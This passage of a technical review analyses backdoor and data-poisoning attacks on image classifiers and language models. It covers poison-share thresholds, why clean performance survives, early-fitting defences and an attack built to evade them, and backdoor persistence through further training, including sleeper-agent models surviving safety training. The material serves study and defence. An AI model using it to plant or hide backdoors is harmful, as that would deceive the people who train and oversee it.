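The gradients of the poisoned examples have to cancel those of the clean data. If 10% of the data is poisoned, the average poisoned gradient must be 9 times as long as the average clean one. At 1% it must be 99 times as long, and at 0.1% 999 times. This agrees with the expectation in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) that poisoned examples in such attacks have much larger gradients than clean ones, pointing in the opposite direction.

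Whether poison can produce such gradients depends on the loss. In least-squares regression the labels can be any number, so the error on a poisoned example can be as large as the attacker likes, and Lu and colleagues show that any weights are reachable with any share above zero. Logistic regression is different. An example with score $t$ in favour of its label has a gradient whose component along the weights, multiplied by their length, is

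$$w^\top g = \frac{-t}{1+e^{t}}.$$

This is never below $-0.278$, a value it takes at $t = 1.278$. An example with a low score has little to push with, and one with a high score is already satisfied and stops pushing. Let $G = w^\top g_{\text{clean}}$. If $G$ is positive, the clean data pulls the weights towards zero, and the poison must push them outwards by the same amount. It can do so only if

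$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \ge \frac{G}{0.278}.$$

The left-hand side is the ratio of poisoned to clean examples. For $G = 0.05$, the attacker needs at least 18 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones. With fewer, no choice of poison will hold the model at those weights. If $G$ is negative, there is no minimum ratio. A squared loss on labels of $+1$ and $-1$, as in Flynn and colleagues' classifier, has a threshold of the same form, with 0.25 in place of 0.278.

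The threshold applies to one exact set of weights. Lu and colleagues note that an attacker with a broader goal can list all the models that would achieve it and needs to reach only one. For a backdoor in a linear classifier, this removes the threshold altogether. Multiplying all the weights by a small number $c$ leaves clean accuracy and ASR as they were and shrinks every score by that factor. For small $c$, the formula above then gives

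$$G \approx -\frac{c\,m}{2},$$

where $m$ is the average score that the original weights give clean examples in favour of their true labels. In the Gaussian mixture, $m$ is positive for any classifier that does better than chance. $G$ is then negative, and some poison can hold the model at the shrunken weights whatever its share.

This calculation uses Lu and colleagues' assumption that poisoned inputs can have any size and content, as does the theorem that a single oversized example is enough. The poisoned inputs that produce these weights may look nothing like photographs. The calculation shows only that the logistic threshold does not set a minimum share of poisoned examples for backdoors.

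For deep networks, the cancellation condition is also much easier to meet with a backdoor than with an attack on accuracy. A model that misclassifies ordinary inputs has a large clean gradient, which the poisoned examples must keep cancelling for as long as training continues. A backdoored model classifies ordinary inputs correctly, so its clean gradient is close to zero and can still be small when multiplied by 99. If the network also fits the poisoned examples, the average gradients on clean and poisoned data are both nearly zero, so there is almost nothing to cancel.

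The same reasoning applies to differentially private training, a defence that caps the length of each example's gradient and adds random noise. With a cap of $C$ and 1% poison, the poison can keep the model at a given set of weights only if the average clean gradient there is no longer than $C/99$. Backdoored weights can meet that limit, so the cap alone does not rule them out. In an experiment by Souri and colleagues, the cap and noise together cut the attack success rate from 85% to 13%, but clean accuracy fell from 92% to 70%.

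## Why normal performance survives, and when it does not

A backdoor is of little use to an attacker if the model's ordinary answers show the owner that something is wrong. In most experiments clean accuracy hardly changed, but accuracy measures only how often the model's top answer is right, not how confident the model is. The clean loss also rises when the model becomes less confident in the true answer. It is the average of $-\log p$ over ordinary test inputs, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the true answer. If $p$ falls from 0.99 to 0.80 on every image, accuracy stays at 100% while the loss rises from 0.01 to 0.22. For language models, researchers usually report perplexity, the exponential of the loss per token.

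The damage also depends on whether a trigger marks the poisoned examples. Suppose a phrase appears many times in a language model's training data. In clean documents the same word always follows it, but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the occurrences are poisoned and have a different word there. If nothing distinguishes the poisoned occurrences, the model minimizes its training loss by giving the right word a probability of $1-\varepsilon$. With 10% poison, perplexity at that point in clean text rises from 1 to 1.11, but accuracy stays at 100% because the right word is still the most probable.

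Poisoning without a trigger simply corrupts the training data, because the model has to compromise between contradictory examples. When a trigger precedes every poisoned occurrence, the examples no longer contradict each other, so the model can learn both the clean and the poisoned continuations without performing worse on clean text.

### Clean accuracy on images

Most of the image backdoors described so far reduced clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. The larger losses occurred when the poisoned images were hard to tell from clean ones, as with Chen and colleagues' nearly invisible cartoon. The faintest square in Wang and colleagues' MNIST experiment left clean accuracy at only 82%.

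Contradictory labels alone don't explain a loss that large. Even if the poisoned 5% of images had no trigger, the true label would normally still be the most common one for each digit. Those networks also gave the attacker's label to 72% of the triggered images. To respond to such a faint square, they may have become so sensitive that some clean images set off the same response.

### Clean accuracy and benchmarks in language models

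Souly and colleagues use "clean accuracy" in a narrower sense. In their language-switching experiments, it is the share of trigger-free texts that the model continues without switching to German. A model could lose most of its knowledge and still score 100%. Poisoning Pythia did not change this measure at all, so they also tested the model's general abilities.

For that test, they trained Pythia on five batches of only poisoned data near the end of its training, then on 995 clean batches. They compared it with the original model on eight standard benchmarks. Scores fell by an average of 0.04 percentage points. The largest change was a 1.0-point drop on a set of logic questions, but when they re-ran the original model on those questions, its score differed from the published one by 1.5 points.

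This was a mild test, because five batches are about 0.0035% of Pythia's training run and the clean batches that followed may have repaired some of the damage. The 72 models that Souly and colleagues trained from scratch cannot settle the question either, because there was no model trained without poisoned documents to compare them with.

The result for fine-tuning was less clear. Souly and colleagues compared one Llama model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, with the original model and with one fine-tuned on 1,000 unpoisoned examples. Each test had 100 questions.

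| Test | Original model | Fine-tuned without poison | Fine-tuned with poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy (school science), correct | 95% | 50% | 75% |
| ARC Challenge (harder science), correct | 84% | 41% | 54% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning), correct | 76% | 58% | 69% |
| XSTest (harmless questions that look harmful), refused | 6% | 29% | 39% |

On the first three tests, the poisoned model scored 7 to 30 percentage points lower than the original model but 11 to 25 points higher than the model fine-tuned without poison. The second comparison is fairer because it holds the fine-tuning constant. The fine-tuning data contained only free-form answers, and part of the drop from the original occurred because the models had trouble answering multiple-choice questions with a letter. Souly and colleagues suggest that the poisoned model may have lost less because its training data was more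 varied.

Each test had 100 questions, so the difference between two models' scores has a standard error of about 7 points from sampling alone. Only the 25-point gap on ARC Easy is clearly larger than chance would explain, and it comes from comparing just one model of each kind. The poisoned model had a clean accuracy of 100% as Souly and colleagues define it, so that measure is a poor guide to a model's other abilities.

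### Room for a second behaviour

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) uses spare capacity to explain how a model can learn the attacker's behaviour without losing any of its own. A backdoored classifier in effect combines two classifiers, one for each behaviour, so the attack needs a class of models that can represent both.

Let $\mathcal H$ be the set of classifiers that the learner can choose from, $D$ the distribution of clean inputs and $h^\star$ the classifier that labels them correctly. The *memorisation capacity* is the largest number $k$ of separate sets of inputs $X_1, \dots, X_k$ that the learner can label at will without changing its answers on clean data. For every choice of labels $b_1, \dots, b_k$, some classifier $h$ in $\mathcal H$ must satisfy

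$$h(x) = b_i \ \text{ for all } x \in X_i, \qquad \Pr_{x\sim D}\bigl[h(x) = h^\star(x)\bigr] = 1.$$

The second condition means that clean data almost never falls in any of these sets. In a backdoor attack, the sets consist of triggered inputs.

Manoj and Blum prove that a backdoor attack exists if the capacity for sets of triggered inputs is above zero, and that no attack can succeed under the conditions they set if it is zero. If the capacity is at least $k$, an attacker can plant $k$ backdoors at the same time, each with its own trigger.

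The memorisation capacity can't exceed the VC dimension, a standard measure of a model class's complexity. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way, and taking one input from each of the $k$ sets gives $k$ such inputs. The memorisation capacity can be much smaller than the VC dimension because it measures only the flexibility left over after fitting the clean task.

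A linear classifier on small images shows how to count the capacity. Suppose each image has 784 pixels, of which 84 have brightness 0 in every clean image. The weights of those 84 pixels don't affect the clean scores $w^\top x$. Suppose also that every clean score lies between $-3$ and $3$, and that the trigger raises one of the 84 pixels, $j$, to a brightness of 0.5, which changes the score by $0.5\,w_j$. If $w_j = -12$, the score falls by 6, so every triggered image scores $-3$ or less and gets the label $-1$; if $w_j = 12$, every triggered image gets the label $+1$. The learner can set each of the 84 weights separately, so the capacity is at least 84. In general, if clean data occupies $s$ of $d$ dimensions, the capacity is at least $d-s$.

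When clean data fills the whole space, as in the Gaussian mixture model, any change in the direction of $w$ changes the label of some clean inputs, so the capacity is zero. Backdoors still work in that model with a small loss of clean accuracy, because the trigger moves inputs to places where clean data is rare. Zero capacity rules out a backdoor that loses no clean accuracy, but a practical attacker can accept a small loss.

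The theorem shows that the weight $w_j = -12$ is available, but not that training will reach it. A penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$ adds $72\lambda$ to the loss at that weight, and if the poison share is small, gradient descent will stop at a weight much closer to zero. With Li and Liu's smallest set of digits, the same architecture failed to learn the trigger at a poison share of 4% but mostly learned it at 10%, although its capacity was the same.

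### Measuring the damage to clean text

With spare capacity, a model can keep its normal performance, but it may still lose some in a real training run. Halder and colleagues measured this loss by training language models with 135 million to 1.3 billion weights on web text. For each poisoned model, they trained an unpoisoned twin with the same architecture, number of training tokens and schedule. The damage $\Delta$ is the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, so $\Delta = 0.05$ means the poisoned model's perplexity is 5% higher than its twin's.

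Each poisoned example was a short chat in which the user's message contained a trigger, a fixed string of punctuation. The reply was random text in one set of runs and a French translation of an English document in the other. Without an attack success rate, the results don't show whether the models learned the backdoor while their clean perplexity rose.

The damage approximately followed a power law,

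$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the share of poisoned tokens and the power $a$ is not a whole number. Both $C$ and $a$ changed during training and were higher for larger models at the end of the planned training run. The comparison between sizes has a complication, because the largest model trained on 39.9 billion tokens, twice what the paper's own formula for training length gives.

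Some damage would occur even if the model learned the backdoor perfectly, because the twins train on the same total number of tokens and the poisoned model therefore trains on a fraction $\varepsilon$ less clean text. A small reduction in clean data should raise the loss roughly in proportion, which by itself would give $a = 1$.

### Why smooth models predict a power of 2

Halder and colleagues found the fractional power surprising because a simple argument predicts $a = 2$. Let $L_P$ be the loss on clean data, with its minimum at the weights $\theta_0$, and let $L_Q$ be the loss on poisoned data. Training on the mixture minimises

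$$(1-\varepsilon)L_P(\theta) + \varepsilon L_Q(\theta).$$

For a small poison share, Cinà and colleagues' influence formula gives the new minimum,

$$\theta_\varepsilon - \theta_0 \approx -\varepsilon H^{-1} g,$$

where $H$ is the clean loss's matrix of second derivatives and $g$ the gradient of the poison loss, both at $\theta_0$. The weights therefore move in proportion to the poison share. But the clean loss is flat at its minimum, so a small movement has no first-order effect on it. The second-order term gives

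$$\Delta \approx \tfrac12 (\theta_\varepsilon-\theta_0)^\top H (\theta_\varepsilon - \theta_0) = \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\, g^\top H^{-1} g.$$

Cutting the poison share by a factor of 100 cuts the damage by a factor of 10,000. Halder and colleagues prove a more general version that allows the test loss to differ from the training loss, as long as both are flat at $\theta_0$. If the losses are analytic (equal to their own power series) and $H$ has no zero eigenvalues, the formula for the damage can contain only whole powers of $\varepsilon$.

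The invented phrase from earlier illustrates the rule if clean documents continue it with either of two words equally often and poisoned documents always use the first. Without a trigger, the model learns a probability of $(1+\varepsilon)/2$ for the first word. Clean perplexity at that point rises by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}$, an increase of 0.5% for 10% poison and 0.005% for 1%. In the original version, where clean text always used the same word, the rise was roughly proportional to $\varepsilon$ because the best clean probability was 1, the edge of the possible range, where the loss still has a slope instead of being flat.

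The same expansion helps explain why backdoors are hard to notice. A clean model does not minimize the loss on triggered inputs, measured against the attacker's label, so poisoning lowers that loss in proportion to $\varepsilon$ but raises the clean loss only in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. Clean accuracy in Seddik and Seddik's neuron also does not change to first order in the poison share. When poison changes a weight that clean inputs don't use, such as the weight on a pixel that is dark in clean images, that change does not raise the clean loss even to second order.

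The expansion holds only for small changes to the weights. When a model's attack success rate (ASR) is near 100%, its weights have usually changed too much for the expansion's first terms to predict the drop in normal performance.

### How rare, large examples change the power

A fractional power requires one of the theorem's assumptions to fail. Halder and colleagues construct a linear regression in which this happens. Each training example carries information about just one of the model's $P$ weights, and there are $D$ examples. The size $U$ of a clean example has a heavy tail,

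$$\Pr(U > t) = t^{-q} \quad\text{for } t \ge 1,$$

so most examples are small but a few are enormous. To limit the influence of extreme values, the learner clips everything above a cut-off $\tau$. A low cut-off discards information from large clean examples. A high one exposes the model to more damage, because the poisoned labels in this model grow with $\tau$.

Suppose first that each weight has many clean and many poisoned examples. Clipping then biases every weight by an amount proportional to

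$$\int_\tau^\infty t^{-q}\,dt \propto \tau^{-(q-1)},$$

and poison shifts every weight by about $\varepsilon\tau$. The damage is the square of the total error. Leaving out constants, the best cut-off and the damage are

$$\Delta = \bigl(\tau^{-(q-1)} + \varepsilon\tau\bigr)^2, \qquad \tau \propto \varepsilon^{-1/q}, \qquad \Delta \propto \varepsilon^{2-2/q}.$$

If each weight has only a few examples, a small poison share leaves most weights untouched. A fraction proportional to $\varepsilon$ have a poisoned example, with too little clean data to dilute it. Each of these weights moves by about $\tau$ and adds about $\tau^2$ to the squared error. Clipping likewise affects only the weights that happen to have an example larger than $\tau$, a fraction of about $\tau^{-q}$. This gives

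$$\Delta = \tau^{-q} + \varepsilon\tau^2, \qquad \tau \propto \varepsilon^{-1/(q+2)}, \qquad \Delta \propto \varepsilon^{q/(q+2)}.$$

For $q = 2$, with all constants set to 1, the formulas give these values:

| Case | Damage at 1% poison | Damage at 0.01% poison | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many examples per weight, $\Delta \propto \varepsilon$ | 0.04 | 0.0004 | 100 times |
| Few examples per weight, $\Delta \propto \varepsilon^{1/2}$ | 0.2 | 0.02 | 10 times |
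| Smooth model, $\Delta \propto \varepsilon^2$ | – | – | 10,000 times |

With $q = 3$, the two heavy-tailed powers are 4/3 and 3/5. For any $q$ above about 1.24, the damage falls more slowly when each weight has few examples.

The two results differ in the order of two limits. If the amount of data per weight grows without bound before the poison share shrinks, the power is $2-2/q$. If the data per weight stays fixed while the share shrinks, the power is $q/(q+2)$. In practice, the important quantity is the average number of poisoned examples per weight, $\varepsilon D/P$. With 1,000 examples per weight, a 10% share gives an average of 100 poisoned examples per weight, while a 0.001% share gives only one for every hundred weights. The second result therefore eventually applies if an attacker keeps reducing the share.

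Halder and colleagues' simulations of this regression agree with both powers for $q$ between 1.5 and 4. With $q = 2$, the fitted power fell from 1.0 to 0.5 as they reduced the data per weight.

The result depends heavily on how the learner clips the data, and it requires the learner to adjust the cut-off to the poison share. With a fixed cut-off, the damage again contains only whole powers of $\varepsilon$. The loss of clean performance from clipping is also partly an artefact of the model. Each regression weight is a ratio of two quantities that the model clips at different levels. Because the clean labels contain no noise, clipping both at the same level would leave the ratio exact and clean performance unchanged.

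### From the regression to language models

Language-model training has no explicit cut-off of this kind, but Halder and colleagues argue that its limited length acts as one. Near the end of training, they approximate the loss by a quadratic bowl that is steep in some directions and nearly flat in others. After a further time $T$, training has learned a fraction

$$1 - e^{-\lambda T}$$

of what there is to learn in a direction with curvature $\lambda$. For $T = 100$, this fraction is almost 100% when $\lambda = 0.1$ but only 9.5% when $\lambda = 0.001$. Training time therefore acts as a cut-off on $1/\lambda$, which plays the role of $U$ in the regression.

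The argument then needs several hypotheses. The values of $1/\lambda$ must have a heavy tail. The clean signal that the model has yet to learn and the effect of the poison must both be spread over the flat directions according to power laws. The optimiser's scaling of each weight must also stay fixed over the period. Under these hypotheses, the remaining clean error falls like $T^{-\beta}$ and the influence of the poison grows like $T^{\gamma}$. At the training time where the two effects balance,

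$$a = \frac{2\beta}{\beta+\gamma}.$$

Some evidence supports the first hypothesis. Halder and colleagues estimated the curvatures of a model with 168 million weights and found a heavy tail with an exponent of about 0.33, although the estimate becomes unreliable for the flattest directions. With their neutral choices for the remaining constants, this exponent gives $a \approx 1.14$. They present the argument as a plausible mechanism and acknowledge that several of its assumptions are untested.

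A more serious difficulty is that the balancing time depends on the poison share, growing like $\varepsilon^{-1/(\beta+\gamma)}$, whereas the experiment compares different shares after the *same* amount of training. At a fixed time, their formula reduces to

$$\Delta \approx A\varepsilon + B\varepsilon^2, \qquad \text{local power} = \frac{A + 2B\varepsilon}{A + B\varepsilon}.$$

If $A$ and $B$ are positive, the local power lies between 1 and 2, and equals 1.5 where the two terms are equal, regardless of the tail exponents. A fitted power in that range could therefore come from a mixture of linear and quadratic damage, without any heavy tail. For smaller models, Halder and colleagues attribute a fall in the power from 1 towards 0 to the approach to a similar balancing time. But at a fixed time, two positive terms of this form can't produce a power below 1. Testing the predicted value of $a$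 would require longer training at smaller poison shares.

All three power laws predict very little damage at the poison shares used in backdoor attacks. Suppose a poison share of 10% raises clean perplexity by 5%. If the same law holds over the whole range, a share of 0.001% raises it by 0.05% for a power of 1/2, 0.0005% for a power of 1 and 0.00000005% for a power of 2. Benchmarks like those that Souly and colleagues used could not detect even the 0.05% increase.

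## How fast backdoors are learned, what else sets them off, and how long they last

Ordinary benchmarks can miss a backdoor, but the loss on individual training examples sometimes points to it, because in many attacks the loss falls much sooner on poisoned examples than on clean ones.

In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) compared how fast networks learn poisoned and clean images, using nine attacks on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the training images poisoned. In all nine, the average loss fell faster on poisoned images than on clean ones during the first few epochs, and in six it was almost zero on poisoned images after two epochs. Of the three slower attacks, two work through the network's internal features and one adds a wave pattern to correctly labelled images. The loss on poisoned images also fell faster for attacks with a higher attack success rate (ASR) and when a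 larger share of the training images was poisoned.

### A defence that uses early fitting

Li and colleagues turned this head start into a defence. For the first 20 of 100 epochs, training minimises

$$\operatorname{sign}(\ell - \gamma)\,\ell, \qquad \gamma = 0.5,$$

where $\ell$ is the ordinary loss on one example. Once an example's loss drops below 0.5, the sign flips and training pushes the loss back up. Clean examples hover around the threshold, while many poisoned ones fall well below it because the network learns them so quickly. The defender then sets aside the 1% of examples with the lowest loss. For the remaining 80 epochs, training lowers the loss on the other 99% and raises it on the 1%. Without the threshold, the selection works badly, because by epoch 20 many clean images have a low loss too.

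Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the defence cut the average attack success rate (ASR) from 97.7% to 7.7%, and clean accuracy rose from 83.6% to 84.8%. The highest ASR with the defence was 29.8%, for an attack whose trigger combines ordinary image features.

At a poison share of 10%, the network keeps training on at least nine tenths of the poisoned examples. The defence can still work because it averages the loss separately over the isolated examples and the rest, which gives each isolated example 99 times the weight of any other. If all the isolated examples are poisoned and all poisoned examples have equally large gradients, the pull to unlearn the trigger is 11 times the pull to learn it. The ratio falls to 2 at 50% poison and to 1.4 at 70%. In Li and colleagues' stress test with four attacks, the ASR after the defence was between 5% and 27% at 50% poison, and between 5% and 69% at 70%.

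### Why poisoned examples speed each other up

Guan, Sun and colleagues, in *Attacking Neural Networks with Neural Networks*, explain early fitting with a product of gradients like the one in the neural tangent kernel. With step size $\eta$, a step on example $x'$ lowers the loss on $x$ by approximately

$$r(x', x) \approx \eta\, \nabla\ell(x)^\top \nabla\ell(x').$$

Let $r_{pp}$ be the average of this influence over pairs of poisoned examples, $r_{cc}$ the average over clean pairs, and $r_{pc}$ the average over mixed pairs. At a poison share of $\pi$, the loss on poisoned examples falls faster than the loss on clean ones by

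$$\pi\, r_{pp} - (1-\pi)\, r_{cc} + (1-2\pi)\, r_{pc}.$$

If poisoned and clean examples don't affect each other, the model fits the poisoned ones earlier only when they help each other much more than clean ones do. They must help each other more than nine times as much when 10% of the training examples are poisoned, and more than 99 times as much when 1% are. Guan and colleagues measured the three terms on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the examples poisoned, and the first term dominated in the early epochs for three attacks.

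A short calculation for the network's last layer shows where such a large influence can come from. Let $h$ be the features that enter this layer, $p$ the list of predicted probabilities, and $e_y$ a list with 1 at the label $y$ and 0 elsewhere. The product of the two gradients is then

$$\bigl[(p-e_y)^\top(p'-e_{y'})\bigr]\,\bigl[h^\top h'\bigr].$$

Suppose an untrained network gives each of ten classes a probability of 10%. The first bracket is then 0.9 for two examples with the same label and $-0.1$ for two with different labels. Every pair of poisoned examples gets 0.9, because they all have the target label. Clean pairs from ten equally common classes average zero, because one in ten gets 0.9 and the rest get $-0.1$. Part of the head start therefore comes from the shared label. But clean images of the target class have the same advantage, so the label alone does not give the poisoned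 images a head start over them. The trigger also has to make the poisoned images' features similar, which raises the second bracket.

Guan and colleagues call this similarity between features *synchronization* and measured it at several depths of the network. Images poisoned with the *BadNets* patch had more similar features than clean images did, starting in the first group of layers. For an attack that slightly warps the whole image, the difference appeared only in deep layers. They argue that similarity in shallow layers carries through to deeper ones and speeds up learning more than similarity that arises only near the output.

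To test this, they built an attack whose poisoned images have little in common in the early layers. They generated a different pattern for each poisoned image, but chose all the patterns to activate the same deep neurons in a network trained on clean data. After each of the first five epochs, they selected the 10% of training images with the lowest loss. The table gives the largest percentage of the poisoned images found in any of these selections. Random selection would find 10%.

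| Attack on CIFAR-10 | ASR | Poison caught |
|---|---|---|
| *BadNets* patch | 99.9% | 91.3% |
| Blended picture | 100.0% | 89.3% |
| Warped image | 99.7% | 71.9% |
| Feature collision | 100.0% | 64.0% |
| Deep-neuron patterns | 98.7% | 25.4% |

On German traffic signs, the same method caught only 1.3% of the deep-neuron poison, so the network learned those images later than most clean ones. Li and colleagues' defence also failed against this attack. On CIFAR-10, it left an ASR of 42% and cut clean accuracy from 85% to 6%, probably because most of the examples it made the network unlearn were clean.

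Li and colleagues argued that fast learning is a fundamental requirement of a successful backdoor. Guan and colleagues' attack is a counterexample, and there are others at low poison shares. The largest language models that Souly and colleagues poisoned with 250 documents did not begin to show the backdoor until more than halfway through training. Li and Liu's theory also predicts slow learning when poison is scarce, because the learning time is inversely proportional to the poison share. Early fitting is common when the poisoned examples are plentiful and similar to one another, as they were in the nine attacks.

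### Can a defender tell a trigger from a natural feature?

Clean data also contains patterns that a network learns quickly and relies on heavily. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that it is impossible to distinguish a trigger from these natural patterns without some assumption about the data or the attack. In one demonstration, they pasted computer-generated hats onto cat photographs in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. A model trained on these photographs tended to classify other images as cats when they added a hat. In another, they added a tennis ball to a photograph, which made a model trained on unmodified ImageNet more likely to answer "tennis ball".

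An attacker planted the hat but not the tennis ball. Comparing the model with one trained on unaltered data would reveal this, but a defender with only the altered dataset can't do that.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose to assume that the trigger is the *strongest* feature in the data. They define a feature as any yes-or-no property of an input, such as "contains a hat". Let $g(k)$ be the average output, on examples with the feature, of models trained on random subsets of the data that contain exactly $k$ other examples with it. Here the output is the margin by which a model favours the example's training label. The feature's strength is the effect of one more example,

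$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k).$$

If $p$ training examples contain the trigger and each random subset is half the data, the assumption is that $s(p/2)$ is larger for the trigger than for any other feature that appears in $p$ examples.

To estimate strength without knowing the trigger, they trained 100,000 small residual networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 and fitted a linear formula that predicts each example's output from which other examples were in the training set. They then searched for a group of examples that raise each other's outputs the most. This mutual effect is close to Guan and colleagues' $r_{pp}$, but measured by retraining instead of by comparing gradients. In each of eight attack settings, they removed the highest-scoring 10% of the data (20% in one setting) and retrained. Accuracy on triggered images rose from 11–76% to 83–85%.

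One of Khaddaj and colleagues' own settings violated the assumption. With 5% relabelled poison, a subset of half the data contained about 1,250 poisoned images, and adding one more barely changed the output. The trigger's strength was so close to zero for this reason, even though the attack worked very well. A randomly chosen poisoned example scored higher than a randomly chosen clean one only 61% of the time, where 50% is chance. This rose to 99% when they used subsets of 30% of the data.

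The failure follows from the S-shaped curve of attack success. In Hayase and Oh's truck-and-deer experiment, going from 100 to 300 poisoned images raised the ASR by about 0.1 percentage points per image, while going from 300 to 1,000 raised it by only 0.006 points per image. A feature can thus look weak because the model has already learned it thoroughly. Khaddaj and colleagues justify their assumption with the mean value theorem. If the output rises by $G$ over $p$ poisoned examples, its slope must equal $G/p$ somewhere. But the slope need not have that value at $p/2$, and $G/p$ shrinks as the attacker adds more poisoned examples. Khaddaj and colleagues could spot the failure and change the subset size because they knew which images were poisoned. A defender would have to try several sizes, with up to 100,000 training runs for each.

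Khaddaj and colleagues also argue that a natural feature stronger than the trigger would make a better trigger, so a defence would have no reason to prefer removing the planted one. But the model may need a strong natural feature, and their example of one is the appearance of a rare dog breed. When 1.5% of the data is poisoned and the defence removes 10%, at least 85% of the removed examples are clean. Clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points in their experiments.

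The success of their defence also does not single out this assumption as the right one. They compared the defence with an earlier method that assumes poisoned examples do not improve accuracy on clean ones. The earlier method gave higher accuracy on triggered images in six of the eight settings. It did worse in the other two, where the poisoned images had correct labels and no adversarial perturbation, so the network could still learn something useful about the class from them.

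### Variants of the trigger

Image backdoors often respond to patterns that resemble the trigger. Zhu, Tang and colleagues measured this tolerance in *Gradient Shaping*. Their *trigger effective radius* is the smallest change to the trigger area of an image that makes the model change its answer, averaged over many triggered images. For the *BadNets* patch on CIFAR-10, this radius was much larger than the corresponding radius for the features of ordinary images, so the network tolerated larger changes to the trigger than to what it had learned from clean data.

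A wide radius helps defenders who use trigger inversion, which runs gradient descent on the input to find a small pattern that sends images to one class. Any pattern close enough to the trigger will do, and a wider radius means more patterns are close enough. Zhu and colleagues compared ten attacks and found that Neural Cleanse, a detector that uses trigger inversion, did better against those with a larger radius. The radius accounted for 60% of the variance in detection scores, but with only ten attacks, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 90%.

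Flynn and colleagues' linear classifier gives one reason why variants of the trigger also work. Training with squared loss pushes the average score of a poisoned example, $\alpha b - a$, towards 1. If it reaches 1 and $a = 0.8$, the trigger contributes $\alpha b = 1.8$. A variant that retains a fraction $q$ of the trigger contributes $1.8q$, which is enough to change the answer on an average image once $q$ exceeds 0.44. If a detector squares its input, as Seddik and Seddik's neuron does, the contribution is $1.8q^2$ and the threshold rises to 0.67. Such a detector also responds to the trigger with its sign reversed, for example a darkened patch where the attacker used a brightened one.

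In both models, the boundary lies well short of the full trigger because no training image with a partial or distorted trigger keeps its true label. Zhu and colleagues added one correctly labeled image with a noisy trigger for every ten poisoned examples. This shrank the radius within which altered triggers still work, and Neural Cleanse's detection score for the *BadNets* patch fell from 79.9% to 54.7%, close to the 50% of random guessing. A stronger inversion method still scored 80.2%, down from 91.8%. The attack success rate stayed above 95%, so a backdoor can work without a wide radius.

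Zhu and colleagues also offer a theorem about why a narrow trigger is hard to find, but its formula is wrong. They treat the search as a series of jumps that ends once it lands in the valley around the trigger. If a fraction $s$ of starting points lie outside the valley and each step has a probability $q$ of landing in it, the probability of success after $n$ steps is

$$1 - s(1-q)^n.$$

The paper has $(4-q)^n(1-q)$ where it should have $(1-q)^n$. For $s = 0.9$, $q = 0.1$ and $n = 10$, the corrected formula gives a probability of 69%, while the published one gives about $-660{,}000$. The corrected formula still supports the qualitative claim, since a wider valley lowers $s$ and tends to raise $q$.

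The radius measures the most damaging small change, so it doesn't predict how well a trigger works after everyday changes to an image. The ASR of the ordinary *BadNets* patch was 91% under the mildest brightness change and 75% under the most severe. Contrast changes lowered it much further, to 70% at the mildest level and 7% at the most severe. The narrowed trigger's ASR was 4 to 16 percentage points higher than the ordinary patch's at every level of contrast change, and about twice as high at the three most severe levels, although the narrowed trigger should have been more fragile.

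### Near-triggers in language models

For language models, Souly and colleagues report a similar measure, *near-trigger accuracy*, which is how often the model behaves normally when the trigger is replaced with a similar-looking but different phrase. It stayed high when they fine-tuned Llama over a wide range of poison counts and dataset sizes, and in the Pythia runs that mixed poisoned and clean examples. Batches containing only poisoned examples lowered it somewhat, but it recovered quickly once clean training resumed.

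These backdoors seem more precise than the image ones, but the studies measure precision differently. Zhu and colleagues use an optimiser to look for the smallest change that breaks the trigger, while Souly and colleagues try substitute phrases chosen in advance. A language model also receives text as separate tokens, so replacing part of a phrase can change its internal representation a great deal, whereas a pixel can change by a tiny amount. Clean text may also make these backdoors more precise, because it contains many unusual names and phrases followed by normal writing, which teach the model not to react to every odd string of words.

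### What survives further training

Li and colleagues' experiments with the *BadNets* patch on CIFAR-10 help show whether a backdoor disappears when someone removes the poison after training and continues with clean data. They used their early-fitting method to set aside 20% of the training data as suspect, twice the amount of poison, then compared several ways of repairing the network.

| Treatment | ASR | Clean accuracy |
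|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 85.4% |
| Discard suspects, fine-tune all layers | 99.1% | 83.6% |
| Discard suspects, fine-tune the last layers | 22.3% | 77.7% |
| Discard suspects, train a new network | 11.2% | 86.0% |
| Keep suspects, shuffle their labels | 30.2% | 83.8% |
| Keep suspects, raise the loss on them | 3.0% | 86.1% |

The figures in the last row are identical to those for the full defence with only 1% of the data set aside.

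A new network trained on the remaining data had an ASR near chance, so hardly any effective poison was left. Yet fine-tuning the old network on the same data left its backdoor almost intact. Shuffling the labels or raising the loss worked far better, and both methods use the triggered images instead of discarding them.

In language models, clean training did weaken a backdoor, though slowly. Souly and colleagues trained Pythia to switch to German after the trigger until the ASR was close to 100%, then continued with clean text for at least 1,700 steps, which is about 3.6 billion tokens but only 1.2% of Pythia's full training run. The ASR fell for all three mixtures of poisoned and clean batches they tested, but by different amounts. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. Because they tested only three mixtures, they draw no conclusion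 about which way of planting a backdoor makes it last.

In the run with five fully poisoned batches near the end of Pythia's training, the attack success rate fell by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in the number of clean training steps that followed.

Backdoors sometimes survive post-training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues found that the backdoors they planted during pretraining did not survive it, but two earlier studies they summarise found more persistence. In *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data of models with up to 7 billion weights. A backdoor that produced gibberish survived both supervised fine-tuning and training on human preferences, but backdoors that made the model obey harmful requests mostly did not. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison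 and colleagues (2024) used fine-tuning to plant backdoors in models from Anthropic's Claude family. These survived standard safety training, especially in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering.

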